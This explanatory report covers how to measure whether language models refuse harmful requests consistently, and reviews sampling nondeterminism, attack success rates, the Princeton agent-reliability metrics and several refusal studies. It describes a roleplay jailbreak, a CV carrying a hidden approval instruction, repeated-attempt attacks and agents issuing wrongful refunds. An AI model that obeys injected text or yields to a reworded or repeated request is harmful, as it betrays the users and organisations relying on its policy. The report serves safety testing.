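# Consistency, stability and predictability of language models under attack: definitions and measurement

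## What a single safety test shows

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that release these models train them to decline certain requests, such as for help defrauding a pensioner. To check this training, a tester sends the model a harmful prompt (the text that goes into the model) and records a pass if the model declines. But a model that declines a prompt once may comply when the tester repeats or rewords it. Researchers have therefore begun to measure three further properties: whether a model repeats its decision on an identical prompt (consistency), whether the decision survives small changes to the prompt (stability), and how well anyone can forecast the decision (predictability).

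### How a model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the process. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software called the decoder then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model starts again with the longer text.

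Temperature enters in the second step. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then the probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
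|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the least likely token's probability from 0.1% to almost 8%. Lowering the temperature makes that token less likely but still possible. At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the most likely token every time instead.

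The decoder draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, model, text and numerical conditions, the decoder draws the same tokens. Changing the seed may change a token, and because the model computes the next scores from all the text so far, one different token can change everything after it. This could decide the result of a safety test, since one run might open with an apology and then decline, while another opens with "Certainly" and then complies.

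Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and a server that handles many users' requests in one batch may change the order depending on who else is using it. Hydari and Iqbal explain that when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which of them comes first. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to small open models at temperature zero under five seeds. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differing texts still reflected the same decision.

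### The terms of a safety test

Suppose a company trains a model to host a quiz and never to give away an answer before the player has guessed. A player asks for the answer to question seven and the model declines, which is called a refusal. The player then asks for a short play in which a quizmaster reads the answer sheet aloud, hoping the model will reveal the answer. This second request is a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term in much the same way in its terminology of attacks on AI systems, and adds that the attacker in a jailbreak is the system's primary user.

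Prompt injection can come from material that a model reads rather than from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a recruitment system that reads CVs. A candidate hides a line in the document asking for approval, and the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the technology itself, which "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies the term more broadly to any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which would include the quiz player's jailbreak. NIST separates direct injection, by the user, from indirect injection, through material that the model reads. The indirect sense is more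 useful for testing because it distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks like the one on the recruitment system, which have different victims and in which the user is not the attacker.

A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, must also decide whether a response broke the policy. Larsen's judges could choose between refusal, partial answer and compliance. If the quiz model had answered, "Think of a long river in Egypt," they would probably have called that a partial answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used a stricter rule that counts any response to a harmful prompt, even incoherent text, as a failure unless it contains an explicit refusal.

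The choice of judge can determine the result of a test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models. One kind translated the request into a language with little training data. A judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this method a success rate of 96.0%, while a model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. When the researchers read the final responses of one target model, they found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English.

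Figures of this kind are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. If the quiz player wants ten answers and gets four, the ASR is 40%. The usual rule, which Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly, counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. An ASR is therefore a share of goals, not of responses, and it means little without the number of attempts (hence "ASR at k attempts"). *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts give an expected ASR of 87.5% under the first rule and 12.5% under the second.

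The right rule depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST classifies attackers by their goals, such as misuse or the theft of private information; their capabilities, which range from sending queries to altering the model or the documents it reads; and their knowledge, which ranges from complete to almost none. The quiz player wants answers, knows nothing of the model's inner workings and can only type. The threat model should also include the number of attempts, since a player limited to three messages poses a smaller threat than one who can send a thousand. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that a single ASR assumes the attacker uses one chosen set-up. A defender also has to worry about prompts that succeed only under other variants of the same attack.

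### One response is one draw

Suppose the quiz model refuses the request for answer seven 98 times in 100. Its failure probability p, the chance that one run of the prompt produces a response that breaks the policy, is then 0.02. A tester who runs the prompt once has a 98% chance of recording a pass. For a far safer model, with a p of 0.001, the chance is 99.9%, so a pass barely helps the tester tell the two models apart. Broadwater models each run as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a biased coin, and points out that for a single prompt the failure rate measured after one run can only be 0 or 1, so one run cannot give the quiz model's true rate of 0.02.

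What happens over many runs follows from a short calculation. The chance that one run passes is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of them pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. Either all the runs pass or at least one fails, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each run of a prompt (p = 0.02), the chance of at least one failure is 18% over 10 runs, 64% over 50 and about 87% over 100. At 35 runs, a failure is more likely than not. The total rises because there are more runs, while the chance of failure on each run stays the same. A tester who runs the prompt 100 times will still see no failures about 13% of the time.

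In an experiment close to this case, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording and without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a failure. They then collected 100 responses to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default of the software they used. The phrase-matching judge recorded at least one failure for all 50 requests, and the model judge did so for half of them. The phrase-matching figure is unreliable because some of the responses it counted were incoherent. An informal reading by hand put the share of requests with at least one failure at about 42%. All three figures are well above the zero found with single responses, but a result on one small, old model does not carry over to current ones.

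The formula assumes that runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the next, and that p stays constant. Broadwater treats this as a practical approximation that shared model state, temporary server conditions or rate limits can break. On a fully controlled machine, at temperature zero or with the same seed every time, every run gives the same output, so repeating the test does not raise the chance of a failure. If someone keeps asking within one conversation, the model processes its own earlier refusals before it answers again, so each attempt is in effect a new prompt. An attacker who learns from each refusal deliberately changes the odds, so Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks.

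A published average failure rate can mislead when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark runs 1,000 prompts once each and records 20 failures. A reasonable estimate of the average failure rate is 2%, but two very different models could produce that result. In the first, 20 prompts might fail every time and the other 980 never. In the second, every prompt might fail one time in fifty. If each prompt is run 100 times, the first model fails at least once on 2% of prompts and the second on about 87%. Putting the 2% average into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^100 gives about 87% for both models, which is right for the second but far too high for the first. *The Great Pretender* avoids this mistake by giving each prompt its own failure probability p and assuming independence only between runs of the same prompt.

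A single test establishes only point-in-time compliance, meaning whether the model kept to its policy in one test of one prompt under one configuration. The configuration includes the model version, the temperature, the seed and any standing instructions from the developer. Such a result is a fairly good guide to what the model usually does. Larsen compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the most common decision over 20 runs of the same prompt, spread over four temperatures, and they agreed in 92.5% of cases. With the temperature held fixed and five runs for comparison, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. But the most common decision is a weak standard because it ignores the runs that went the other way. A prompt that the model refuses 11 times and answers 9 times counts as refused, and the quiz model, with its p of 0.02, would look nearly perfect.

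A single pass on a safety test shows that the model refused one prompt once. It does not show whether the model would refuse the same prompt again, whether it would refuse a reworded version, or whether anyone could have predicted the refusal.

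## Compliance, consistency, stability and predictability told apart

Take the quiz model again, and let p be its failure probability on a given prompt.

Point-in-time compliance is the result of one run, so a tester learns little about p from it. Consistency is how often the model makes the same decision when a tester reruns the identical prompt under the same conditions. It depends only on p for that prompt, and is highest when p is 0 or 1 and lowest when p is 0.5. Stability is how often the decision stays the same when small changes are made to the input without changing the request. It depends on whether p differs between, for example, "What is the answer to question seven?" and "Tell me answer seven, please." Predictability is how well someone can forecast the model's behaviour, either on one request or as a failure rate over many. It depends on p and on what the forecaster knows.

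Stability requires a judgement about which changes are small. Most people would count a typo or a synonym as small. The request for a play about a quizmaster has the same aim, but it is a jailbreak rather than a rewording.

### Four imaginary quiz models

A model can have some of these properties and lack the others, as four invented versions of the quiz model show.

The giveaway model reveals the answer to anyone who asks, however they word the request. This makes it perfectly consistent, stable and predictable, even though it breaks the rule every time.

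The coin model reveals the answer with a probability of one half, so it passes half of all single tests and is as inconsistent as a model can be. Its failure probability, p, is stable because it stays at 0.5 however the question is worded. But a tester who ran each wording only once would see the decision change about half the time, and could mistake inconsistency for instability. A tester who knows p can forecast that about 500 of the next 1,000 responses will break the rule, but can only guess whether any particular response will.

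The literal model is perfectly consistent but completely unstable, because it refuses "What is the answer to question seven?" every time and answers every rewording of it. A tester could repeat the original wording 1,000 times without seeing a failure.

The rivers model always reveals the answer when it is a river and refuses every other question. If one question in 100 has a river as its answer, the average failure rate is 1%. Once the company knows the pattern, it can predict every failure and could block questions about rivers.

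| Model | One test of the original wording | Consistency | Stability | What someone who knows the model can forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway | Fails | Perfect | Perfect | Every decision |
| Coin | Passes half the time | None | Same odds for every wording | Only the overall rate |
| Literal | Passes | Perfect | None | Every decision |
| Rivers | Passes on 99 questions in 100 | Perfect | Perfect | Every decision |

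Consistency and stability together do not guarantee predictability either. Suppose the coin model tossed its coin once for each question and always kept to that result. Every rerun and rewording would give the same decision, but nobody could predict the decision on a question no player had asked yet.

However, inconsistency limits how well anyone can forecast a single response. Even a forecaster who knows p exactly can do no better than to forecast p, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). This error is 0.25 for the coin model and about 0.02 for a model with a p of 0.02.

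### The Princeton framework

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) drew similar distinctions for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as rebooking a flight. They studied how industries with dangerous equipment judge reliability. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate how likely each one is. The researchers used such practices to identify four dimensions: consistency, robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change), predictability, and safety (how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results). They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

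Outcome consistency is the metric closest to consistency as defined above. The tester runs each task several times, finds the share of successes, p, and computes (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Using the share of failures as p would give the same result.

| p | 2p − 1 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

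An agent that always fails therefore scores as highly as one that always succeeds, and the giveaway model would get a perfect score. Real agents can also score higher on consistency while completing fewer tasks. Princeton University's results page *Claude 3 Haiku* reports an outcome consistency of 0.76 on customer-service tasks for this small Anthropic model from 2024, which completed only 20.5% of them. In the overall table of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent that completed 50.3% of its tasks scored only 0.55.

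This formula corrects an earlier version that gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, whether they split four to one or three to two. The corrected version is still a rough guide when each task gets only five runs, as in the Princeton experiments. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly. An agent with a 2% chance of failure on each run of a task would have a 90% chance of scoring a perfect 1 on it.

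The other consistency metrics compare an agent's runs by the actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers calculated it for faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Robustness to reworded instructions resembles stability, but it compares average accuracy. An agent that succeeded on half of its tasks in the original wording, and only the other half after rewording, would score 1 even though the result of every task had changed.

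For predictability, the agent reports its confidence c, from 0 to 1, that it has completed a task. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A separate metric, calibration, measures whether an agent succeeds on, for example, about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Another, discrimination, measures whether it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79 for predictability, but its confidence does not help identify its failures.

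The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks on which the agent broke a rule, and the average severity of those violations. Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety.

### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want bookings changed or refunded. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

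They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and they injected faults into one in five tool calls. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had broken a rule, for instance by refunding too much.

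Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Consistency also depended on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

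Most agents handled faulty tools well, but they varied more on reworded instructions, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 in the tracker. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and the most accurate agent in the tracker's overall table scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained common.

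The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers calculated the total. Robustness makes up a third of it, and every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so that third had little room to rise. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, an article about an earlier version of the study, that slower progress need not be slow. A straight line through their data at that time would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They doubt progress will be linear because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

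Two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The finding that a more accurate agent is not always more consistent is better supported, since a few clear cases are enough to show it.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Rabanser and colleagues studied natural variation and accidental faults, and excluded deliberate attacks. Their rewordings imitate hurried customers, so the average result over them estimates what such customers will experience, but not how the model will perform against an attacker who searches for one wording that works.

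The quantity to measure therefore changes. For ordinary users, it is the average of p over the prompts that they send, with common prompts counting for more. For an attacker who can make k attempts, it is the largest value of

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

that the attacker can reach by choosing k prompts, where p₁ is the failure probability of the first prompt, and so on. Like the simpler formula for a single prompt, this assumes independent runs and an attacker who does not adapt.

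The rivers model fails on 1% of ordinary questions, but a player who knows its weakness needs only one attempt to get an answer. A player who does not know it and tries 100 random questions has a 63% chance of at least one success. A player who wants the answer to question seven will never get it, because that answer is a mountain. The worst case therefore depends on the whole threat model, including the attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and target. An attacker who discovers the pattern can use it to predict every failure, just as the company can.

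*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a low average failure probability does not show that a model is secure, because attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences. It recommends combining adversarial testing with worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning, in which the analyst works out how attacker and defender would respond to each other. The worst case is much harder to measure than an average. If a tester's most successful prompt has a p of 0.3, the true worst case is at least 0.3, and a better attacker may find a prompt with a higher p.

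In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to NIST, members of the same group argue that inconsistency is a security weakness even without an attacker. For example, an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests is not enforcing the refund policy. They recommend reliability tests alongside adversarial ones, which seems right because the two measure different risks.

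### Three senses of predictability

The Princeton metrics measure only one kind of predictability, the agent's confidence in its own work. The researchers considered other methods, such as having a second model review the work or training a program on past results. They chose self-assessment because it is practical for customers who use a model through a standard interface and cannot see its internal scores. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that self-assessments are often poorly calibrated and can change with the phrasing of the question.

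The choice also departs from the engineering practice behind the framework. At a nuclear plant, engineers forecast the reactor's failures. The equivalent for a language model is for an outside person or program to estimate, before the model responds, how likely it is to refuse a given request. Researchers can check these forecasts for calibration and discrimination too.

A third kind of forecast is about frequency, such as how many of the next million prompts will produce a violation. Developers need this forecast before a release, when they have results from only a small test.

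Success at one kind of forecast does not guarantee success at another. The rivers model might report complete confidence that it never gives an answer away, and be wrong every time a river comes up. An outsider who knows the pattern could still forecast each decision perfectly. But the outsider could not forecast the monthly number of failures without knowing how many river questions players will ask, and a new geography round could raise the rate from 1% to 30%. For the coin model, the failure rate is easy to forecast but any single response is not.

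### The same words in other papers

Other researchers use these terms differently. Larsen's Safety Stability Index measures how much repeated runs of the same prompt agree, which this report calls consistency. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for agreement across reruns and rewordings, and applies "stability" to the sequence of actions an agent takes.

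Their output score is the average similarity between all pairs of responses to a prompt and its variants. Suppose a tester applies it to refusals, using the original wording and four rewordings, and scores each pair of decisions 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The literal model refuses once and answers four times, so 6 of the 10 pairs match and the score is 0.6. The coin model would score close to that, 0.5 on average, although the literal model is perfectly consistent and the coin model is not consistent at all. A tester who wants to know what to fix should measure reruns and rewordings separately, as Raj and colleagues do in their test for sequences of actions.

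"Robustness" in the Princeton framework covers broken tools and changed data formats as well as rewording, so it is broader than stability. Security researchers often use the word to mean resistance to deliberate attack, which the Princeton experiments did not test.

The older, engineering meaning of "reliability" is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay close to this meaning and say that a reliability claim must state its conditions, including expected adversarial ones. They also warn that a count of failures can be turned into a rate only if someone has recorded how much the system was used. For example, ten known jailbreaks would be alarming in 1,000 conversations but might be trivial in a billion.

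Rabanser and colleagues argue that the older definition does not yet fit AI agents, because people have not agreed on what counts as a failure and cannot list the tasks agents will meet. They present their metrics as a working measure rather than a new definition. The older definition and the metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The giveaway model never performs its intended function, so an engineer would call it wholly unreliable, but its outcome consistency is perfect.

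### Why safety stays out of the Princeton total

Any single score for reliability allows a good result on one dimension to offset a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, proves that this can happen with any weighted average. For example, if four dimensions including safety count equally, a system that scores 0 on safety and 1 on the other three averages 0.75, and ranks above a system that scores 0.7 on all four. The study concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have already met a safety requirement, but not to show that they meet it.

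Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average, so they treat safety as a separate, hard constraint. The overall score therefore does not measure safety. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 for overall reliability on τ-bench but followed all the rules on only 36% of the tasks.

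The separate safety score is itself an average. The researchers weight a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on one task in 100 therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity violation on four tasks in 100. The first might delete a customer's records while the second makes small clerical errors. The paper also reports the number of violations at each level of severity, which a deployer would need to tell the two agents apart.

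## Consistency when the same prompt is run again

To measure consistency, a tester sends one prompt several times under the same conditions and compares the model's decisions. The decisions can differ because of random sampling or, even at temperature zero, because of rounding and batching.

### Deliberate randomness

Besides setting the temperature, developers can exclude unlikely tokens before the decoder draws one. Hydari and Iqbal describe two ways to do this. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share (this "p" is not the failure probability). Keeping three tokens, or a share of 0.9, would stop their toy customer-service model from ever denying the request. Two services that run the same model at the same temperature can therefore have different failure probabilities.

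### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition changes the total of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

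Such errors matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another machine set-up, the same model gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% after the same text, so the two answers continued with different words.

This explains why results differ between machines, but a user who sends the same prompt to the same service twice can also get two different answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed this to batching, because the size of a batch affects how the software splits up its additions. In Hydari and Iqbal's summary, the software often gives identical results for an identical batch, but users cannot choose whose requests share theirs. The software lacks batch invariance, the property that the result for one request does not depend on the others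 in its batch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the lab's conclusion that varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying results. The effect does not depend on the type of chip.

The lab rewrote the affected calculations so that batch size no longer changes their results, and used the new code to run a small open model, Qwen 3 8B, deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this code to offer a deterministic mode. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by a company that sells code-editing software, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With batch-invariant code, all the outputs matched, with an overhead of about 34%. These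 are a vendor's summary figures, and some of the 80 different texts may contain the same decision.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of numerical precision by running four open models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in the 16-bit format BF16 varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. Its accuracy did not vary in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps. On a larger maths benchmark, more than 90% of this model's answers differed at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

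The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less on AIME, by 1.7 and 1.9 points. Near-ties have more chances to occur in a longer answer. The largest figure also comes from a very small test, in which each problem is worth 3.3 points. All the tasks were maths or programming, so refusals were not tested. They may vary less, since the first few words of an answer can determine whether the model refuses.

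FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### Four measures on one set of runs

Suppose a tester asks the quiz model for the answers to four questions, five times each. A hint counts as a partial answer.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Majority agreement | Estimated failure probability |
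|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Answer | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Hint | Refusal | Refusal | Answer | Hint | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The flip rate is the share of prompts that receive at least two different decisions. Questions 2 and 3 do, so the flip rate is 50%.

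Majority agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common decision. Larsen calls it the Safety Stability Index (SSI). Its average here is 0.8. Questions 1 and 4 both score 1, because the measure does not depend on whether the repeated decision was right. The same is true of the flip rate and the Princeton score for outcome consistency.

The estimated failure probability is the share of runs that broke the policy. If only full answers count as failures, questions 2 and 3 have the same estimate, although question 3 is much less consistent. If hints count too, the estimate for question 3 rises to 0.6.

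The fourth measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs of a prompt succeed, where success means not giving the answer away. For k = 2, the tester estimates it as the share of all possible pairs of runs in which both succeeded. The five runs of question 2 make ten pairs, and four of these include the failed run, so pass^2 is 0.6. It is also 0.6 for question 3, 1 for question 1 and 0 for question 4, so the average is 0.55. The average is 0.65 for k = 1 and falls to 0.25 for k = 5, since only question 1 succeeded in all five runs.

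The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a common measure for maths and programming, where one correct solution may be enough. Pass^k is more useful for refusals, since a single failure may cause harm. If an attacker sends each prompt k times, the expected attack success rate is 1 minus the average pass^k.

### Why flip rates from different studies cannot be compared

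A prompt avoids a flip only if every run passes or every run fails. If there are two possible decisions and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one flip in n runs is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure probability p | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

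The same model could therefore have a flip rate of 23% when each prompt is run five times and 64% when each is run twenty times. With enough runs, every prompt flips unless its p is exactly 0 or 1. Adding a third label, such as "partial answer", also raises the flip rate, because two decisions can then differ in more ways.

Majority agreement also changes with the number of runs, but in the opposite direction. The coin model, which reveals the answer half the time, would average about 0.69 over five runs and 0.59 over twenty, and would approach 0.5 as the number of runs grew.

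More runs make the estimated failure probability more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, so it is the better figure to compare between studies, as long as they use similar prompts and the same definition of failure. Comparing pass^k also requires the same value of k.

### Larsen's four models

Larsen took the 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, and used the plain requests without any jailbreak. He ran them on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt under five seeds at each of four temperatures, which makes 20 configurations and 70,080 responses in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled them as refusals, partial answers or compliance. The current version of the paper, with revised numbers, gives these flip rates:

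| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |

The figures for a single temperature measure consistency, because only the seed changes between runs. The figures for all 20 runs, which Larsen emphasises, are higher because they include changes of temperature and give each prompt four times as many chances to flip.

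The models' ranking by consistency depends on the temperature. Llama was nearly as consistent as Gemma at temperature 0 but the least consistent of the four at 1.0. Greater consistency did not mean more refusals. Gemma had the lowest flip rate over all 20 runs but refused least often, while Qwen 3 had the highest flip rate and refused most often.

Changes at temperature zero probably come from rounding, though some come from the judge, which occasionally gave identical texts different labels. There were more flips at higher temperatures, but the share of responses that complied was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because some of the text was too incoherent to help anyone.

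Many of the flips were also mild. With three labels, the average flip rate over all 20 runs was 24.9%. It fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, so in more than half of these cases the model moved only between refusing and partly answering. When he counted partial answers as compliance, the rate was 17.8%. The 11.4% is the most serious figure for a security tester because it covers prompts that a model sometimes answered in full and sometimes did not.

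The flips were concentrated in requests for copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests, 20% of 30 about misinformation and none of 15 about self-harm. One request for copyrighted content received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Larsen argues that the models' training left it unclear whether reproducing such material counts as harmful, which seems plausible. A model can quote one line of a song, summarise the rest or print the whole text, and the boundaries between these responses are less clear than those between responses to a request about self-harm.

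These category figures are approximate. They imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total Larsen gives for any model is 125, so some prompts may fall into more than one category. He also does not state which model the figures describe. Even so, copyright accounts for a large part of the instability, so a flip rate for the whole set is a poor guide to how consistently a model refuses more dangerous requests.

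Larsen also reports that, within each model, prompts with more compliance had lower majority agreement, and interprets this as inconsistency on borderline requests. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when a model refuses most prompts every time, any prompt it sometimes answers will have both more compliance and less agreement than the prompts it always refuses.

To find out how many runs a tester needs, Larsen drew samples of different sizes from Llama's 20 responses to each prompt. A single run agreed with the most common decision across all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, three runs on 95.1% and ten runs on 97.8%. He recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

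This advice is too lenient for security testing, because reporting only the most common decision hides occasional failures. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, there is only a 14% chance of seeing a failure in three runs, and a 40% chance in ten. The agreement figures are also somewhat too high, because the runs in each sample were included in the result that Larsen compared them with.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

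Broadwater measures the probability of failure by running each prompt many times at different sampling temperatures. He named the method Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) after a practice in electronics, where engineers expose components to heat and vibration so that faults appear sooner.

He began with one small Google model, Gemma 3N E4B, to check that repeated runs would reveal failures. Its failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. For the main experiment he chose about 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. He tested Gemma, Qwen 2.5 7B and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the open GPT-OSS 20B, on these prompts. An ordinary test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, while the stress test ran each prompt 100 times at zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

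GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged the responses under Broadwater's strict rule, which counts gibberish and evasive answers as failures. He also calculated failure rates under narrower definitions for two of the models at temperature zero:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
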